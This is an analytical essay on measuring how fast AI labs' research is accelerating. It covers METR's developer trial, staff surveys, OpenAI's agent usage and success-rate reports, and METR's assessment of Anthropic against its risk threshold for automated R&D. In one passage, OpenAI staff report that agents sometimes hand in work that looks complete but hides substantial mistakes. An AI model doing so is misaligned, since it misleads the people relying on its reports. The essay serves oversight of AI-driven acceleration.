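METR's distrust of such answers goes back to an experiment it ran in early 2025, with tools that are now long out of date. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on major open-source projects for an average of five years. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the procedure. The developers took 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, split the larger ones into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They recorded their screens as they worked and reported how long each task took. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

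Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a study in which developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers in the trial believed they were taking 20% less time, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold estimate by that factor would give 2.7, but nobody knows whether the error stays the same size with better tools, larger gains and a different kind of work. The trial most weakens claims of small gains, because it shows that people can believe AI is helping when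 it is slowing them down. Someone who reports a fourfold gain would have to be overestimating by a factor of four for there to be no gain.

METR began a follow-up to track how the effect was changing, but in February 2026 it explained why it could no longer trust the design (METR 2026). Many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and these were probably the developers AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so the time they spent on any single task was hard to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that some participants withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up.

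The refusals and the withheld tasks make the measured gain too small. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. In the *Progress Report*, METR says that more recent models cause "material acceleration", meaning uplift for individual developers. Some people online summarized the update as an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects that METR never claimed this and had said that the data were too compromised for a reliable result.

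A lab that tried to repeat the trial on its own staff would probably meet more resistance, because its researchers have better agents and use them all day. Such trials are the most rigorous way to check self-estimates, but they are now hardest to run where staff give the largest estimates.

### A survey that Anthropic used to show low risk

A company can also use its staff's opinions to argue that AI is doing little. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which METR reviewed, cited a staff survey in support of its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including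 its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report gave only a summary of the survey results, so outside readers could not have spotted the miscount.

The survey in the system card for Mythos Preview is too small to give a precise estimate of staff opinion. According to METR (2026), 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it. One changed answer would move that result by more than five percentage points. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all comparable staff who hold this view could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

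Asking whether the model can replace a junior colleague is also a poor guide to pace, because every respondent could say no while getting three times as much done with its help. An outsider who took a low count of yes answers as a sign that the lab was still moving at its old speed would probably underestimate it. METR later found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Treating everything a lab publishes about itself as boasting would therefore lead to mistakes too.

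### Who wrote the code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This automation share, measured in lines, is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's code and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically. The company's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code that never enter the shared codebase.

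A high share of code written by Claude does not show that engineers write less themselves, because the share could be just as high if Claude had only added code on top of theirs. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day, all typed by hand, and now merges 800, of which Claude wrote 80%. The other 160 lines are more than the engineer used to write altogether. In practice, many of those lines are probably generated automatically too, and one Anthropic employee said in the spring that they had written no code themselves for about five months.

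Code per engineer is closer to a measure of uplift, though Anthropic says its eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa derived an uplift of more than two from that figure. The argument starts with researchers who spend half their time coding and half thinking, on projects that need the two in fixed proportion. If coding took no time, they could finish twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. An eightfold rise is impossible under those assumptions, so researchers must be using more code for each hour of thought, and they would only do so if the extra code were worth something.

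The value of the extra code remains uncertain. In a discussion of Kwa's post, one commenter described being able to test more product ideas than before while finding good ones about as often. A team like that would produce far more code but gain little beyond the lower cost of each test. Kwa's estimate would also be too high if agents wrote longer programs to do the same job.

### How much of the research Claude leads

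Anthropic has tried to measure automation across research as a whole. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Todd extrapolated this rise.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. An AI rater may overrate work that resembles its own. It may also miss contributions people made in conversation, since people leave a less complete written record of their work than agents do. Both errors would make the share too high. Using the same kind of rater throughout would make the trend more reliable than the level, unless the raters improved or their standards changed.

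Small extra projects could also raise the share. If people lead 100 projects and Claude then starts 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude leads 26% of all projects, counting each equally, though people lead as many as before. The share also depends on a sharp line between leading and helping. If Claude gets slightly better at many tasks that were already close to that line, the share can jump from almost nothing to a quarter while the help staff receive rises much more gradually.

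Anthropic also uses Claude to judge its coding sessions. A session succeeds if Claude clearly completed what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Anthropic warns that changes in the mix of work can move these rates in the short term. The increase suggests that staff can hand over vaguer tasks than they used to, but it is weak evidence of how much time this saves, because a researcher may still have spent hours checking the result.

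### Running time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI published two reports on its own research in the autumn of 2026. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also states that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

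An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday come to 24.8 hours, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates. Those hours are spread over many agents running at once, including agents that other agents start. The article cautions that the figure does not mean that one AI did more than three human days of research in a day. But Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that agents were producing "more than three days of research output" for each human day. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* similarly reported that the typical research employee's "output" had risen 124-fold since December, but that number presumably counts the text that agents generate.

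Running time is an input, like the hours that staff spend at their desks. An agent that pursues a bad idea all night adds to the total, and a better agent that finishes a job in half the time reduces it. The figure shows how heavily researchers use agents, but it almost certainly overstates uplift, since the reading in Fortune is right only if agents are as productive as researchers for every hour they run.

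OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) put the median researcher's daily use of agents in October at $2,400, up 62% from September, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, not on what the work costs the company. Spending is only indirect evidence of uplift. A company that lets it grow so fast presumably thinks the results are worth it, but spending can also rise because a newer model costs more to use.

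The heaviest users spend almost ten times as much as the median researcher, so anyone who judges the company by what its most enthusiastic staff post online will picture a way of working that most of their colleagues have not reached. In the September report, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

An outsider can learn more from some of OpenAI's less striking figures. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over the traffic. Agents seem to have shortened the time researchers wait for help, although nobody has published how long that wait used to be.

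The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had acquired far more compute in the meantime, so the record isn't good evidence of faster research. OpenAI notes the extra compute and warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its usage figures. It also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. This fits the view that people still set the direction, but plans take few words, so agents could do much of the planning and still produce little planning text.

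### Which tasks agents finish

Success rates are a more direct measure of research ability than running time. OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam used OpenAI's data on such work to argue that agents do better on benchmarks than in practice. The rates differ widely by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report with some that TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* took from it.

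| Kind of work | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Because of this spread, the average depends on which jobs staff delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of coding jobs. If monitoring makes up a tenth of their jobs, they succeed 30% of the time overall. If it makes up half, they succeed 52% of the time without having improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise. The success rate could also understate improvement, because staff who trust their agents more may give them harder jobs.

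A success rate can be turned into a rough estimate of uplift. Suppose a person spends half an hour checking an agent's work on a task that would take the person three hours, and starts again from scratch if the agent has failed. At a success rate of 23%, the average time is 2.8 hours, which saves almost nothing. At 46%, it falls to 2.1 hours, so the person gets through such tasks 1.4 times as fast. The checking time is invented, but the calculation shows why doubling the success rate can matter a great deal to staff while the total gain remains modest.

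That estimate is probably too low, because failed attempts usually have some value. In the September report, which covered January to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who corrects an agent twice and gets a day's job done by lunchtime has gained a lot, but the job does not count as one the agent completed alone.

OpenAI's scoring could overstate how often agents succeed. In the September report, an AI system classified the outcomes, and the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The remaining tasks were easier to check, and agents tend to do better on such tasks. Staff also told OpenAI that agents sometimes hand in work that looks complete but contains mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. A classifier that missed those mistakes would count the work as a success.

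### What staff would give up

OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that 101 people responded. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount in one question and 30% of its compute in another. People may find such a trade easier to judge than a multiple of their own output, because they are comparing the agents with something whose value they know.

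A team that would give up four out of ten people to keep its agents expects six people with agents to do about as much as ten without. That is an uplift of about 1.7 times if output is proportional to headcount, but less if compute also limits output. Under the earlier formula, with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, losing 40% of its people cuts a team's output by 23%, and losing 30% of its compute cuts it by 16%. A team that would accept either loss to keep its agents would then expect them to multiply its research output by only 1.2 to 1.3.

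These figures are far below the estimates from Anthropic's polls and are probably too low. The question was about OpenAI's frontier agents, so some staff may have assumed that they would still have older ones, whereas Anthropic asked its staff to imagine having no AI at all. People may also be reluctant to give up colleagues, whatever they are offered in return. Still, the contrast shows how strongly the answer depends on the question. In another internal poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer as an assistant along with a model from 2024. The poll did not measure how strong that preference was.

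The same staff credited people with most of the important ideas. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring attributed every main idea behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to humans. Those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, said the same of GPT-6 Astra, but said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts are some evidence of how much of the thinking AI does, but people's memory of who first had an idea in a long conversation is not very reliable.

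Only one figure in the November report bears directly on acceleration. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, while Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. This suggests that OpenAI's progress is about a sixth faster, but the two versions use different benchmarks, and OpenAI says its models score higher on its own version. The increase is small compared with the 11-fold growth in agents' running time per researcher between May and October, though much of that growth probably came too late to affect the models that OpenAI had finished by October.

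## What public releases show, and what METR found inside Anthropic

Outsiders can see when a lab releases a model, how it scores on public tests and which papers the lab publishes, without relying on what companies report about their own staff. Many estimates of the labs' speed use only this evidence, all of which appears after the research, with a delay that the lab chooses.

### Launches and papers

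On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), they are two variants of one underlying model, which Anthropic promoted for its lower cost and greater speed. An outsider counting launches would record two, even though there may not have been a jump in ability. The next day Anthropic amended the terms of its planned stock market listing. There is no evidence that the two events were connected, but a company about to sell shares has reasons besides research for choosing a launch date.

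Anthropic also had unreleased models. METR's study of the company, published on 5 November, listed three of them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes all three as better than any model the public had seen. The oldest had therefore existed for at least three months while outsiders judged the company by weaker models. METR also listed a 2022 model that Anthropic never released.

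Such a delay distorts outsiders' estimates of a lab's speed only if its length changes. Suppose a lab's models gain two points a month on a capabilities index, and the lab always releases a model two months after finishing it. Outsiders then see the right pace, two months late. If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, they see only nine months of progress in those twelve months, or 18 points instead of 24. They therefore underestimate the lab's speed by a quarter. A shrinking delay would make the lab look faster than it is. Outsiders cannot tell from release dates alone whether the delay is growing or shrinking.

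Papers are a worse guide, because a lab has good reasons to keep its best results to itself. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, gave two in a statement defending the company's heavy redaction of METR's report, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that revealing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A lab that takes the second reason seriously has a stronger case for hiding a discovery the more it speeds up research. An outsider who finds no paper on a new training method therefore can't conclude that the lab has no such method.

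Labs choose which research to publish. Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, for example, described their automated researchers in detail, but their experiments were about alignment, where sharing a method does less to help a competitor build a stronger model. A lab can also publish a model's output without releasing the model. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that was still internal. Anyone tracking OpenAI by its publications would have recorded hundreds of results at once, regardless of when the model produced them.

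### The public trend

Public test scores are more useful, because independent groups can check them and compare one model with another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress. Because a complicated curve can always pass close to the points it was fitted to, the paper compared how well each curve predicted other data. Three of the measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up, compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023: Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests.

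The curve that predicted best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Labs train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. These models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Labs began releasing reasoning models in late 2024, when agents did little of the labs' research, so a change in training methods seems to have been enough to speed up progress. An outsider who saw public models improving faster would have been right that progress had sped up, but probably wrong to credit automated research.

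Epoch's index is also a better measure of the field than of any one lab. It rises about 14 points a year, but it tracks the best score from any company, so a lab that starts behind can improve much faster than that for a while without raising the index. To measure one lab's pace, an outsider needs that lab's own scores, including those of its internal models, and only the lab can provide them.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

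Anthropic gave METR those scores. McCandlish says the company began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its researchers wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any increase was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down soon.

According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic shared test scores for internal models, along with sample tasks and what agents spent on them. It also showed METR how much more efficient its methods had become in pre-training and in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. METR received figures on headcount, training compute, spending on agents, merged code and staff surveys, as well as documents about research that agents had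 done on their own. It interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused to share information in a few cases.

METR also depended on Anthropic for help with the analysis. It worked closely with two staff members, whom it believes to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, ETV Bharat reports, but they do give it access to their models and free usage. These ties give METR some reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Its record suggests it can still criticise them, since in May it had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

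### About twice as fast

METR's central conclusion is that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence that METR could publish is a trend in scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's plainer description, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, is that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in estimating the trend from the scores, while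 the wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that also draws on METR's other evidence.

The figure is a ratio of two rates of improvement. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that it doesn't show how much time each team saves or when the next Claude will arrive. News reports often missed this distinction. ETV Bharat wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly", which a reader could easily take to mean that each model now takes half as long to build. But a lab could also double its yearly gain by releasing models as often as before and improving each one by twice as much.

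Including internal models raised the estimate only a little. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR put it at 1.9 and said its figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. The difference is well within the margin of error. The more important finding is that the internal models' scores kept climbing after Claude Mythos, which is why Mowshowitz rejects the idea that Mythos was a single jump.

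The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks a jump accounts for much of the result. Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen. She explains that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. When Ord allows for that gain, he finds that Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

The same scores can produce both figures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after. Measured directly, the lab sped up 1.9 times. If 5 of the 19 points came from one unusually large training run, the underlying pace was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. The models did improve by 19 points, but anyone predicting the next year's gain should start from 14 unless the lab is about to make another similar jump in training size.

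METR repeated its calculation with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave an estimate of around two. Thomas says the estimate varies more across these choices than the confidence interval alone suggests. The period after October 2025 is only a year long and contains few models, so a single unusual one can shift the trend noticeably.

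The speed-up also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic with other developers instead of with its own past. Suppose the other labs in the invented example had gained 14 points a year while this one gained 10. At 19 points a year, the lab would be 1.9 times as fast as before but only about 1.4 times as fast as its competitors. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its competitors had. In either case, an unusually slow start would account for part of the doubling. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, lists this among the reasons METR might have overestimated the acceleration.

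Tadepalli, the economist whose model gave roughly even odds that AI progress would become self-sustaining, tried to check the result against public data. He had expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced, according to Rodriguez.

### Why compute does not explain it

Anthropic trains its models with more compute every year, which makes them better. But METR is confident that compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute growth had not sped up. On an index of this kind, multiplying compute by the same factor each year adds roughly the same number of points each year, so compute could make scores rise faster only if its growth sped up. METR could check compute growth in Anthropic's own records.

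A version of Ord's objection could therefore still apply. If a lab increases the size of its training runs 16-fold in a single step every two years, its compute grows at a constant average of fourfold a year, but any twelve months that include the step contain two years' worth of the resulting gain. So progress can seem to accelerate over a short period even though the long-run growth of compute is steady. METR may have allowed for this in the analysis that Anthropic redacted.

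METR's researchers wrote that a large acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on compute, so some other input would probably have had to grow remarkably. For example, the invented lab's models gained 12 points a year, half of them from compute. To gain 24 points while compute still adds 6, the lab would need 18 from research, three times as many as before. It would have to cut its original ten-week cycle to little more than three weeks, but the experiment alone takes four.

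A real lab can get around this limit by running several experiments at once, learning from smaller ones or choosing better ideas. One Anthropic researcher described the first approach to METR, saying some very promising directions came about because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If many others work this way, the lab could triple its research gains even though no single experiment finishes sooner.

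Others had also underestimated the pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and now says he was seriously wrong. The finding is more credible because people reached it against their own expectations. Most of those who worked on METR's project came to accept the figure of about two, but serious disagreements remained.

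### How much of it is due to AI

METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other causes for about 0.2. Without AI, the models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other explanations. Rodriguez explains that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not have kept it going for a year. The timing also fits, because scores began to rise faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours.

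The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, when the scores and Claude's new abilities coincide. METR says AI's contribution has grown since then. As Thomas notes, a company's methods, data and organisation can all change at once, and separating their effects would be hard even with every record available. METR has not published most of its reasoning for the 80%, so nobody outside can check how it separated them.

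Anthropic staff told METR that the company was moving faster mainly because AI was helping people. METR did not find that Claude was doing the research by itself. It understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described early "signs of life". Marcus may therefore have been right that people were in control, but METR's evidence suggests that a company can double its rate of improvement with people in control.

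METR tentatively found no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months, which bears on the dispute over how far labour can replace compute in research. METR saw the sort of internal records that Whitfill and Wu lacked, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has only METR's conclusion.

### What Anthropic removed

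METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The study's terms let the company delete any information that was not already public, but METR could freely publish its general conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had deleted anything that mattered to METR's findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In response, METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

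McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He called this a trade-off, and said he thought Anthropic had made the right call and that the company was still weighing it up. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the full report and endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

The redactions affect how much weight Ord's objection deserves. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the one part of the analysis that Anthropic had left in. METR says that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders cannot test this reply, but it is plausible because Anthropic says it removed whatever might help its competitors go faster, and that would tend to include the clearest signs of what was working. Still, the published scores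 alone give good grounds for any estimate from about 1.4 to 1.9.

Publishing everything might not settle the matter either. According to the text on uncutnews, much of the hidden evidence has several plausible readings, and researchers at METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to combine it into a single picture. People who have seen the evidence still disagree about what it means.

### The threshold that Anthropic had set

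Whether the figure was above or below two also mattered to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules by which it matches safeguards to its models' abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic reaches that threshold when AI speeds up research enough for it to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

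In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold, and said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the public report, a private version and other internal data. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The public statement was therefore literally true, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5, which helps explain why METR thought the public report understated the acceleration.

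The figures in Anthropic's system cards that autumn were below the threshold too. About six weeks before Mowshowitz's review, the company estimated in the Claude Opus 5.5 card that progress had sped up at least 1.5 times, which does not exclude a doubling. The figure in the Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7. The figures 1.97, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are better read as four rough measurements of much the same thing than as a fall and recovery in pace, because one is a lower limit and at least some of the others rest on different sets of models.

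After reading the November report and the policy, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic soon said much the same. In the 2 November version of its stock market filing, the company had warned that it might be approaching the threshold, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as reached. Rodriguez says that Anthropic based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models, and that it has said only that it is evaluating the implications.

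By METR's central figures, AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.7 times, short of two years of progress in one. But Anthropic did not need to show an exact doubling, because the policy also covers acceleration the company anticipates. Its decision is not an independent measurement, because it came five days after METR's report and a company selling shares has legal reasons to warn investors about serious risks. On the other hand, Anthropic gave up a position that had let it avoid some expensive precautions. McCandlish has also promised a fuller analysis by the company, including where it stands against the policy.

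### One lab, and tasks with right answers

Every published version of the estimate, including Ord's, shows Anthropic's models improving faster than they did in 2024 and most of 2025. If they are improving at 1.4 times the old rate, an outsider who still imagines a human team with better tools would be somewhat out of date. If they are improving at two or three times the old rate, that outsider would expect the next generation of models many months later than it arrives.

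The frictionless picture also fits the evidence poorly, since a doubling is far smaller than the 12-fold gain that users of Anthropic's newest internal model reported. Even if staff greatly overestimated their own gains, much of the extra work doesn't seem to lead to better models.

Both comparisons depend on what the index measures. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and its researchers are less certain how much the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so labs train models on tasks that a program can score, and models may improve most on the kind of work that benchmarks contain.

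Naam found a gap between benchmarks and everyday work at OpenAI and Google, but he lacked the data to look for one at Anthropic. As a result, outsiders have little evidence about everyday work for Anthropic, even though it is the company with the best outside evidence of faster progress on tests.

The measured acceleration also depends on the choice of tests. Todd never got a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch's differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks and Epoch's gives more weight to difficult mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding ability matters more for AI that improves itself. But if Anthropic's models have improved fastest at coding, an index with more coding tasks would show a bigger acceleration than one with more mathematics.

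The index could also miss real gains. METR notes that the index's growth has sometimes understated models' progress outside tests. Rodriguez cites mathematics, where scores have not sped up much even though AI has helped to settle problems that had gone unsolved for decades. A test of problems with known answers stops measuring progress once a model can solve nearly all of them, even if the model then starts on problems that nobody has solved.

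METR measured one change of pace, and that is not enough to show that the pace will keep rising. Rodriguez imagines that if the speed-up keeps growing, two years of progress would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. METR saw hints that some growth rates had risen again recently, and it thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration. But a lab that gets a one-time gain from handing its coding to agents would produce the same twelve months of scores as a lab at the start of a runaway process.

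The study also covers only one company. Anthropic relies heavily on its own coding agents, and its earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Assuming that OpenAI or Google DeepMind has sped up by the same amount would also be mirror-imaging, with Anthropic in place of the observer's own workplace. OpenAI's own figure, the closest comparable one, puts its progress about a sixth ahead of the trend on Epoch's index.

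## Which evidence would tell the pictures apart

Staff estimates, usage figures, release dates and test scores all bear on how fast a lab moves, but many would look much the same whichever picture was right. Heuer designed his formal method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, for this kind of problem. He had noticed that analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely and then check whether the information supports it. It usually does, because most information also supports answers they never considered.

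An analyst using Heuer's method lists every reasonable hypothesis across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, including things that ought to be visible but aren't. The analyst then works along each row, asking how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits them all equally well can't help to choose between them. Heuer compares it to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. The analyst drops such evidence and uses the rest to try to disprove the hypotheses, because one solid contradiction counts for more than a long list of agreements.

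Under the human-pace hypothesis, an AI lab's models improve about as fast as they would have with the same staff and chips but no agents. Under the steered hypothesis, people still choose the direction and judge the results, but agents do most of the work in between, and models improve perhaps one and a half to four times as fast. Under the near-frictionless hypothesis, AI does almost everything, and models improve ten or more times as fast.

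### A worked example

Heuer suggests that analysts can put numbers in the grid by asking how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule turns those numbers into updated probabilities:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses]

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

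| | Human pace | Faster, people steering | Near-frictionless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of seeing "AI writes most of the code" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Probability after that evidence | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Chance of seeing "models improve twice as fast, without faster growth in compute" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probability after both | 8% | 80% | 12% |

That AI writes most of the code barely changes the odds, because it would be unsurprising even at a lab that still waits for people at all the other steps. The doubled rate of improvement changes them a great deal, and alone would put the steered hypothesis at 78%. A lab at human pace would seldom double its rate without extra compute, and a lab with almost no friction should have far more than doubled it.

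Heuer also tells analysts to check how far the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence. Here it depends heavily on the 0.1 for human pace. Someone convinced by Ord's objection about Anthropic's one large training run might raise that figure to 0.35. With the doubling as the only evidence, human pace would then have a probability of 30% and steering 61%.

The starting probabilities matter too. A sceptic who began with 80% on human pace, 15% on steering and 5% on near-frictionless research would end up at 42%, 55% and 3% after seeing the doubling.

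Counting the same evidence twice distorts a judgement more than a slightly wrong estimate does. If an outsider treated METR's finding and a news story about it as separate evidence, their probability of steering would rise from 78% to 96%. Figures for running time, spending and AI-written code also overlap, since they all rise when staff use agents more.

The method also gives a way to judge a lack of evidence. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, American agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer thinks an analyst using his method would have had to consider that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, in which case the analyst could hardly have expected to see them. An outsider who finds no sign that Google DeepMind has sped up should likewise ask whether a sign would be visible yet. If the company uses its best models only internally for several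 months, outsiders would not yet see a recent speed-up.

### Six observations

The next table lists what each hypothesis predicts for six things an observer might look at. The last column shows whether outsiders can see the answer, the lab would have to disclose it, or someone would need access to internal records.

| Observation | Human pace | Faster, people steering | Near-frictionless | How to see it |
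|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from idea to confirmed result | About as long as before agents | Much shorter where results have a clear score, less so elsewhere | Little more than the experiments' running time | Access |
| Waiting time at review | Long, and growing with the volume of code | Short for most changes, long for those people read closely | Almost none | Disclosure |
| Compute per experiment, relative to the largest training run | Roughly steady | Lower, as staff try many cheap ideas | Much lower, as agents find ways to save chips | Disclosure |
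| Researcher headcount against output | Output grows in line with staff and compute | Output grows faster than both, and hiring continues | Output hardly depends on headcount | Headcount partly from outside, output by disclosure |
| Weekends and holidays | Few new experiments start | Agents finish the work that staff left them, then wait | No dip | Access |
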